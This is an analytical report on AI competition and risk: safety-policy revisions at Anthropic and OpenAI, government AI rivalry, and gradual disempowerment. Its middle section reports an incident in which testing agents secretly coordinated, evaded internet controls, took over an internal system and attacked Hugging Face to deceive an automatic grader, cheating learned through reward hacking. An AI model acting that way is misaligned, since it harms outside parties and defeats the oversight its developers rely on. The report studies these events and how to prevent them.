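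### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If the company's models became too capable for its safeguards, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

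Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost.

The company sets out its reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it added three promises that depend on how its rivals behave:

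| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
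| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless rival. In the race model, companies cut the most precautions in that situation.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone could be right, but it depends on how other companies would react. Suppose three companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from about 3% to about 2%, unless the others become more dangerous as a result. The pause would increase the total only if the risk from each of the other two rose above 1.5%. That could happen if the paused company's safety research had been protecting everyone. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, and says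 only that it "looks likely enough" to prepare for.

Anthropic changed its policy partly because of competition, but it also says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. A company with no rivals would have the same difficulty setting out its safeguards years in advance, but it would have no reason to make its willingness to delay depend on the size of its lead.

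The weaker promise alone doesn't prove that Anthropic has acted less carefully. Proof would require a model that Anthropic trained under the new policy and that the old one would have stopped. Anthropic has also taken on new duties that don't depend on its rivals, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But for the most advanced systems, it promises much less than it recommends. For AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to attempt ambitious security research, to keep logs of all its critical AI development and to test its models for dangerous tendencies.

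Some people had relied on the old promise. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy with its own board's approval. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now expect the company to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

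OpenAI has a similar escape clause. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the company reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition narrows the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

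These policies mostly do not cover present harms such as discrimination. Anthropic designed its scaling policy for catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through separate rules for users and separate research. A company could therefore relax its precautions against catastrophe without changing how it treats a biased hiring tool, or the reverse. Competition could weaken both sets of rules, but the revision of the scaling policy is evidence only about the rules for catastrophic risks.

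### Pauses that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models after another agent got around its internet controls, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do.

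Anthropic also paused some work for several weeks. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

Some delays that year were involuntary. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays are evidence that governments can slow a company down, but they don't help explain why a company would slow down by choice.

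Ordinary business caution could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A customer who asks an AI agent to tidy one folder doesn't want it to change the rest of the computer, so a model that ignores the limits of its task is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI's customers might have been the first to suffer, and they could have complained, left or sued. Market discipline works against such faults, as it did against GPT-4o's flattery.

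The timing of the August pauses suggests that fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputations played a part. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic paused after admitting that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI already had an ethical reason to pause in May, when some of its staff first saw agents getting around its controls. But its leaders may not have known about this or understood what it meant, so the delay is weak evidence about their motives.

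Anthropic's later decisions are easier to explain by conscience. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports no incident that prompted the delay. Earlier in the year, the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

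Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. The blog still accepts that the company delayed something, because it had also told investors about a delay, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the claims, but Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because such access is expensive and exposes trade secrets.

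A reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, competition for skilled staff pushes companies towards caution while competition for customers pushes them towards speed. His evidence is an anecdote from an interested party, but something similar happened in September. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI soon after Amodei did so at Anthropic.

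Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay became news. Tech Trenches warns against reading too much into this, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. A six-week delay may also be too short for investors to care about.

Whatever the motives, these decisions weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months and, by Karpf's account, was still winning in September. A more accurate claim is that a company can delay for weeks or months without serious risk, but not for years.

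Companies' motives for pausing matter for predicting what they will do next. If they pause because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, a pause after a break-in is little evidence that they would stop before a catastrophe that gave no public warning.

### What caused the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in happened during a safety test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. For the test, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have and set large numbers of AI agents to work separately on hacking exercises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt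 works for Redwood Research.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score, not for money or on anyone's orders. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about how an automatic system would grade them, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. Its developers had rewarded models for completing tasks and had not caught every case of cheating. One model, for example, had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI later found in its records that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. El and Zou saw something similar in models trained to sell products, but OpenAI found it in a frontier company's own training and could connect it to real damage.

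Some of the exercises were also unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent was therefore about 47 times as likely to bring up one of the unsolved tasks as one of the others. OpenAI had trained its models to keep trying for a long time, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

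Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators name commercial haste as a cause. But OpenAI's own account of the preceding weeks contains several missed opportunities to stop:

- On 26 May agents got onto the internet without permission. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alarm went off. Staff linked it to the hacking exercises but advised that there was no need to stop them.
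- On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and it shut that system down.
- On 7 July the hacking exercises resumed. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. A company in a hurry might restart its tests after two days, but so might a public laboratory that believed it had fixed the problem. To judge whether haste played a part, an investigator would need to know who decided to resume and whether a release date depended on the results. Wijk and colleagues could not determine this because their investigation excluded both the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. The lack of any mention of haste is therefore not good evidence that it played no part.

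Better security might have stopped the break-in without changing what the models had learned to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers told Axios that tighter security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The incident therefore supports the technical explanation more than the incentive one. Without rivals, OpenAI might have kept the exercises switched off for longer in July, but its models would still have learned to cheat, since any developer who rewards a model for finishing tasks can accidentally reward cheating. Incentives do help explain who was exposed to the danger. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to break into other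 systems. That protection covered its customers but not Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. But OpenAI had a respectable reason for leaving the protection out, because it would have learned little about what the models could do from a test with every safeguard switched on.

### Whether more time would prevent a catastrophe

This case could lead to catastrophe much more directly than a skewed job advertisement could. The companies involved are the ones building more powerful systems, and agents that ignore their instructions are already close to what people fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with a similar disposition could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how he chose that timeframe, and even damage on that scale would fall far short of extinction.

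People would lose control permanently only to a more dangerous group of agents, one that kept itself running and either hid from the people looking for it or prevented them from shutting it down. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and their attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. The agents tried hard to deceive the automatic grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

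However, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet. More capable agents could do far more in that time. If AI systems also did most of the work of building their successors, a company might have several more generations of models before it understood what had gone wrong with an earlier one. This is the main reason both pacing documents focus on AI that improves AI.

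How much competition matters here depends on how long it would take to learn to prevent such faults. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that slowing down is not enough and that companies must stop. If reaching the most dangerous level of capability takes six more generations of models, which he considers an optimistic assumption, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days in total. It would probably add less, because the company could keep using its older models for the same research while it waited.

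Anthropic wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model. Even that would add only 12 to 18 months over six generations, assuming each wait delays the next model by its full length. That total is close to the year or two Amodei hopes for.

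## Governments that compete in AI

Even without a profit motive, governments would want powerful AI for their armed forces, intelligence services and international standing. A race could therefore exist without companies, though it would probably be slower, because private investors now pay for most of the work.

### An argument about Lovely's article

Lovely's 2024 Jacobin article summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". One reader objected online that the Soviet Union had built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism, and that in 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research than the United States, Japan or Germany. The reader added that the Soviet Union did not seem to develop dangerous technology more safely, citing the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl. The reader also argued that China's AI industry follows the state's priorities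 of security, control and growth more than it follows the market.

Lovely replied that he was describing the current world, where the leading AI developers are all corporations. A company that replaces its workers with AGI can greatly increase its profits. A government might gain growth and military strength, but it would risk unrest and losing popular support, so it has more reason to hesitate. He also thought governments were more likely than companies to pay to prevent harm to the wider public.

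Another participant suggested that capitalism might speed AI up because people who own computers keep the income from them, whereas officials who spent a fifth of GDP on computers would gain little personally. The reply was that capitalism probably does make AI advance faster, but not by enough to make changing the economic system a useful intervention. So they disagree largely about how much slower a race between governments would be.

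The Apollo programme suggests that a government can spend on this scale. In 1966 NASA received over 4% of the US federal budget. The same share today would be roughly $280 billion a year, the same order of magnitude as technology companies' spending on data centres. But a government needs voters to tolerate such a programme, and Americans in both parties already object to the effects of data centres on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. This supports Lovely's view that governments would hesitate more.

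### Soviet weapons and Soviet accidents

The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence that governments can develop a dangerous technology without a profit motive. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. A race can evidently continue after one side has stopped if the other side doesn't believe that it has stopped.

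In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The victims couldn't sue and newspapers couldn't investigate, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

Chernobyl is a weaker example of a race, because the reactor produced electricity and exploded during a safety test, but it is better evidence about accountability. A test at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know this. The reactor also lacked a strong containment building like the one that kept in most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island, a commercial plant in Pennsylvania.

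The critic's two famous disasters show that abolishing private profit is not enough to make people careful. Because the critic picked them, they can't show whether the Soviet Union had more accidents than capitalist countries for the same amount of dangerous work. In both disasters, the organisation in charge could hide what it knew, which fits Brauner and Chan's point about limited accountability better than a theory about capitalism.

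### What China's government wants

China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and covered national security and social control as well as industry. The state sets the direction, but companies do most of the AI development in China too. Alibaba, for example, which made one of the models that El and Zou trained to sell products, has shareholders and competitors.

Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Schneier on Security describes this as China's bet that lean models trained on older chips will spread widely and perhaps bring national influence. Releasing free models is also a reasonable business strategy. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, so a free model can bring it paying customers. Giving a model away is poor evidence that its maker doesn't care about profit.

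American restrictions may have strengthened China's AI effort. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators largely agree that further restrictions will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026. If the commentators are right, each government's attempt to protect itself gives the other a reason to speed up, and this would happen whoever owned the companies.

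Lovely had also seen claims, which he hadn't yet looked into, that the Chinese Communist Party cares less about AGI than about tools such as facial recognition that help it keep power. If the claims are true and the Party values stability above everything, it would watch its citizens more closely and might also be slower to build an AI system it couldn't control. The same motive would then worsen a present harm but make a catastrophe less likely, whereas a common cause would increase both the harm and the risk of catastrophe.

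### What the US government wants

President Donald Trump gives competition with China as his main reason for refusing to slow AI development. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

Amodei had called for slower development the day before, and Altman had agreed. Both men lead companies with a great deal of money at stake, yet the government, which has no shareholders, rejected the idea. That would be surprising if profit alone drove the race. But other executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, played down the danger, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an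 AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies regard the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

Fear of China doesn't fully explain Trump's position either. He says the United States is "leading by a lot". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a lead would let the country take more precautions, but he treats it as a reason not to cooperate with China: "Why would I want to do anything?" He may want to be first for its own sake. He may also not believe in the danger, since he told reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If so, he could ignore it even without a rival or a profit motive.

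Protecting national security and protecting companies' profits usually call for the same policy, so a government's speeches are a poor guide to which one it is pursuing. The two goals conflict over chips, and the US has put security ahead of profit for the best chips while allowing sales of weaker ones. Nvidia could earn more by selling its best chips to China, but the US government allows it to sell nothing better there than the H200, a second-tier chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. It did so during an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia, which had emboldened members of Congress who want stricter controls, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would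 'stifle' AI industry*.

Governments' wish to lead in AI could also affect near-term harms. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and California has a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A general campaign against state laws could weaken both kinds of protection, as the common-cause claim predicts. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Companies also wanted relief from these rules to cut their own costs, so it is hard to separate national rivalry from profit here.

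### The White House accord

In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on the vetting of advanced AI because he worried it could weaken America's lead in technology. Newsday (2026) reports that he signed a similar order less than two weeks later. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, but only if the developer agrees.

On 29 September he and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. It is one page long and voluntary. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

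1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports.

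The government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord has no common testing method. The outside checks also resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord is a small test of what a competing government will accept. Its measures might make companies more careful, but none of them limits how fast companies build. The dangers it lists matter to national security, and they don't include discrimination. These terms are what one would expect from a government that wants safer models without losing its lead, but they would also suit companies that want to avoid binding rules, so the accord doesn't show which motive mattered more.

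### Talks between rivals

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said his government opposed regulation that would stifle AI. News reports differ on whether he objected to "globalist" or "robust" regulation, and opposing "robust" regulation would rule out much more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that both leaders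 had agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement.

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. He is probably right that the two countries can keep the agreement and still compete. A telephone line and a promise not to let software start a war don't weaken either country's position in the race. Neither government has agreed to limit the size of training runs, a step that would weaken its position.

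### What Apertus can and cannot show

Switzerland has developed public AI without much of a race. Its research funders, universities and supercomputing centres built the Apertus model together on computers the public already owned. Schneier on Security presents Apertus as an alternative to AI that serves either private owners or an authoritarian state.

Apertus shows that people will build a useful model without expecting a profit from it, but not that a public developer would be careful with a dangerous one. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and is far less capable than the best commercial models, so its makers have never had to choose between safety and leading the field. Switzerland also has little prospect of overtaking the United States or China, which gives it less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The US government's wartime atomic bomb project was also publicly funded,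 but its leaders rushed because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

### Security, prestige and tax revenue

Military security depends on relative strength, so a country can become less secure when its rival advances, even if both get richer. A company, by contrast, can make good money in second place. A court can also change a company's behaviour by fining it, but it cannot make an army give up an advantage that way.

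Prestige also depends on rank, but a government that has won it can stop competing for it. After American astronauts reached the moon, NASA's share of the federal budget fell to about 1% by 1975. Caution can also bring prestige, if a leader gains respect abroad by calling for shared rules.

Tax revenue most closely resembles profit, but a government collects it from the whole economy and so would lose more in a disaster. In the earlier testing example, each $100 million round halved the remaining risk of disaster, which started at 1.6%, and the company bought two rounds. If a government ran the project instead and would lose $900 billion in tax revenue in a disaster, the first round would save it an expected $7.2 billion and the seventh about $112 million. It would buy seven rounds, because an eighth would save less than it cost. Lovely's claim that governments will pay more to prevent shared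 losses holds in this case.

Suppose the government now has a rival, and each round of testing delays its system. The government thinks each delay adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a military defeat that it would pay $5 trillion to avoid. Each round then costs it $2.6 billion. A third round would reduce its expected loss by only $1.8 billion, so it buys two rounds, the same number as the company. If it would pay only $1 trillion to avoid the defeat, it buys four.

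Of these motives, tax revenue and the welfare agencies' savings targets are economic, because both are about money. Security and prestige are not, and defining "economic" broadly enough to include them would save the common-cause claim only by making it true by definition. A tax on AI profits might make a company less eager to race, but it would not reduce a general's fear of losing a war.

The narrower claim that organisations take too much risk when the harm falls on other people still holds, and it applies to Meta, a benefits office and a Soviet weapons laboratory. But by this account, the cause is that the people making the decisions are not the ones harmed by them, which can happen under any economic system.

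### Competition without capitalism

Capitalism is a system in which private owners control most productive property and keep the income from it. Competition means that one party's success depends on doing better than another. Either can exist without the other:

| | Close rival | No close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners | OpenAI and Anthropic | A company with a protected monopoly |
| Government | The Soviet nuclear weapons programme | The Dutch benefits office |

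The race model applies to any competing teams, whether companies or governments own them. If hostile governments have twice the enmity of the two teams in the earlier example, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster to 75%. Rival governments might therefore be more reckless than rival companies with the same lead.

Nationalising America's AI companies could raise or lower the danger from AI. It would end the race among them and, by pooling their skill, might lengthen the country's lead over China. But it would also put the whole effort under people who think of China as a military opponent.

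The profit motive probably makes the present race faster by attracting private investment, which governments have not had to ask voters to fund. Removing the profit motive would delay a catastrophe and might leave time to prevent one. That supports the weak form of the common-cause claim, but the Soviet record is strong evidence against the strong form. State rivalry also explains almost nothing about the hospital algorithm or the job advertisements, which did not result from competition with China.

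### Military decisions at machine speed

Governments command armies, so they can cause an AI catastrophe in a way that companies can't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. If one side's software can choose a target in seconds, an opponent that waits for a committee to decide may lose its missiles first, so both sides have a reason to leave people less time to think.

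This would not require a profit motive or hidden aims inside the AI system. An ordinary error, such as mistaking an exercise for an attack, could start a war if nobody had time to catch it. Liao concedes that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war. The agreement announced in November addresses this danger directly, but a human who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still technically involved in the decision. An outside inspector would struggle to tell whether that person could realistically have refused.

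## How ordinary competition could lead to lock-in

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose control to AI without a war or a rebellious AI system. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money. Eventually people would be in control only on paper, like the officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. This would be a lock-in because people would have no way to take control back.

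This route to catastrophe depends more on everyday incentives, and less on technical failure, than any other route. But it has several steps, and each rests on an assumption that could be false.

### Why economies and governments serve people now

People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also because businesses and governments need them. A café owner needs customers with money and staff who turn up, and a government needs workers who pay tax and soldiers who obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed gives people more influence than voting does, and that people overlook this because every society so far has needed its people.

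Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. So most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people, but AI could change that.

### Companies replace their workers

Managers would start replacing workers with AI to cut costs. An accountant needs years of training, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can handle. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, and few such rules apply to AI. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Students might then avoid training for jobs that AI seemed likely to take, leaving fewer skilled people to hire and giving companies another reason to choose AI. Competition speeds this up, but even a monopolist saves money by cutting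 its wage bill.

This step assumes that AI will eventually do nearly everything people can do, including any new jobs that appear. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people moved to other work. If plenty of valuable work remains that only people can do, they will keep earning and the process will stall here.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether that will happen. In a review of the jobs debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" camp, in connection with which it mentions Amodei, that expects demand for labour to collapse across much of the economy within a few years. But it calls the outlook uncertain and asks governments to collect better data. In February 2026, a note from Citrini Research about an imagined AI crisis in 2028 unsettled financial markets. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) reports economists'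 reply that productivity booms have historically fuelled growth. That reply depends on the assumption that AI resembles earlier machines, which the two sides disagree about.

Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while automation advances and then collapse before AI can do everything. Suppose a house survey involves ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine of them. A surveyor can now finish ten times as many surveys, so her time becomes more valuable if there are enough customers. Once AI can do the tenth task for $5, nobody will pay her more than $5 to do it. A lasting fall in workers' share of national income while output kept growing would be a better warning sign than falling wages.

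### Governments come to need their citizens less

Ministers and military leaders would next decide how much to rely on AI. It could make administration cheaper and faster, and rivalry with other states would add to the pressure to adopt it. It could also give leaders more control. Even a dictator now needs human guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas an AI system that works as intended doesn't refuse orders for reasons of conscience, take bribes or build up its own following.

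Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One explanation is that a government funded by oil or minerals gains little revenue by educating its citizens or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments that can tax AI companies instead of workers. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

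They also suggest checking whether this is happening by tracking the share of state revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. In 2022, company taxes provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached similar levels, the curse would be taking hold.

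Some differences between AI and oil make lock-in less likely, and others make it more likely. An oil field keeps much of its value when somebody finds another one, but an AI company can lose its lead as soon as a rival releases a cheaper model. This competition would pass some of the gains to customers and leave less profit for a government to tax. But cheaper AI would also make it easier to replace workers. Oil also runs out, which eventually gives a government a reason to develop its people's skills, whereas AI keeps improving.

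The comparison assumes that governments look after people mainly because they need their work and taxes. The Dutch childcare scandal is some evidence against this, because the state ruined many parents whose labour it benefited from, and the people who eventually helped them didn't rely on any threat that the parents would stop working. But the Netherlands needs most of its citizens, so we can't infer from the scandal how the same government would behave if it needed none of them.

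### Machines shape what people believe

Individuals and media companies would drive the change in culture. AI can offer people personalized entertainment, and more patience and affection than most can find elsewhere. By using AI, media companies would save money and hold people's attention for longer. As more conversation passed through AI systems, anyone who avoided them would miss more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that harmful ideas may no longer die out by harming the people who hold them. A sect that forbade its members to farm would starve or lose out to its neighbours, and its teaching would disappear. An idea that AI systems wrote down, repeated and passed to one another could survive even if it harmed people. This step of the argument depends on AI systems spreading ideas without much human help and on people acting on those ideas.

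Their early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posted conversations with it and newspaper articles about it became training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney did little harm, so it is poor evidence that machines could turn people against their own interests. Twitter's ranking, which favoured angry posts, is a closer example of that danger, though its lasting effect is unclear.

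*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, praises this point about harmful ideas but argues that if people still have much more money than AI systems, they will probably keep their influence over culture too. A commenter replied that people in India and Pakistan, often with very little money, affect American political discussion through anonymous accounts. Culture also shapes what people want to buy, so customers' spending can't be a fully independent check on culture.

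### Why each change makes the others harder to reverse

If AI took most jobs, the obvious response would be to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Suppose the economy of a country of 340 million people grows from $30 trillion to $90 trillion while wages fall to zero. A 25% tax on the whole economy would pay each person about $66,000 a year, so many people could live better than they do now.

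People who relied on government payments instead of wages to buy food could no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike, and the government would not need their taxes. If it cancelled an election, they would have less power to resist than today's workers do. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the payments solve an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state when it depends less on them.

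Other remedies have a similar weakness. A government could regulate AI-made propaganda, but it would then have more power over what citizens hear. Voters could demand limits on AI, but companies that had grown rich from it could use lobbying and advertising to change voters' minds, as tobacco companies did for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that specialists in the economy, the state or culture often expect one of the other two to solve the problem. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three would be losing their need for people at the same time.

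The process could end in two ways. In the milder one, people stay rich but AI systems make most of the decisions that matter. In the worse one, AI companies and the systems they run outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues don't say at what point either outcome would become irreversible, and they call for research to find such thresholds.

The discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another in people's favor, since all of them serve people fairly well today. Prosperous voters could elect a government that protected their incomes and kept the media honest. The links between the systems can work in either direction, and the outcome depends mostly on whether people lose their economic value before they have secured some other kind of power.

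### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, since each does little harm but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

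She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Such a society might fail to handle a crisis that today's society could manage.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical threshold to others. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or just has several bad problems. Her scenario ends in collapse, whereas in the one described by Kulveit and colleagues, the economy may look healthy by the usual measures. A collapse could ruin the companies that sell AI, which gives them a selfish reason to prevent it. They might have no such reason to prevent a prosperous economy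 from leaving most people without influence.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains more concretely how one harm could worsen another. His main idea is that some harms make a society less able to deal with the rest:

- Inequality and unemployment can create political unrest, which weakens the state.
- Frequent cyberattacks and other emergencies can exhaust institutions, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity.
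- Rich people who use private hospitals and live in gated communities may not notice the damage, or may have little reason to repair it.
- Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

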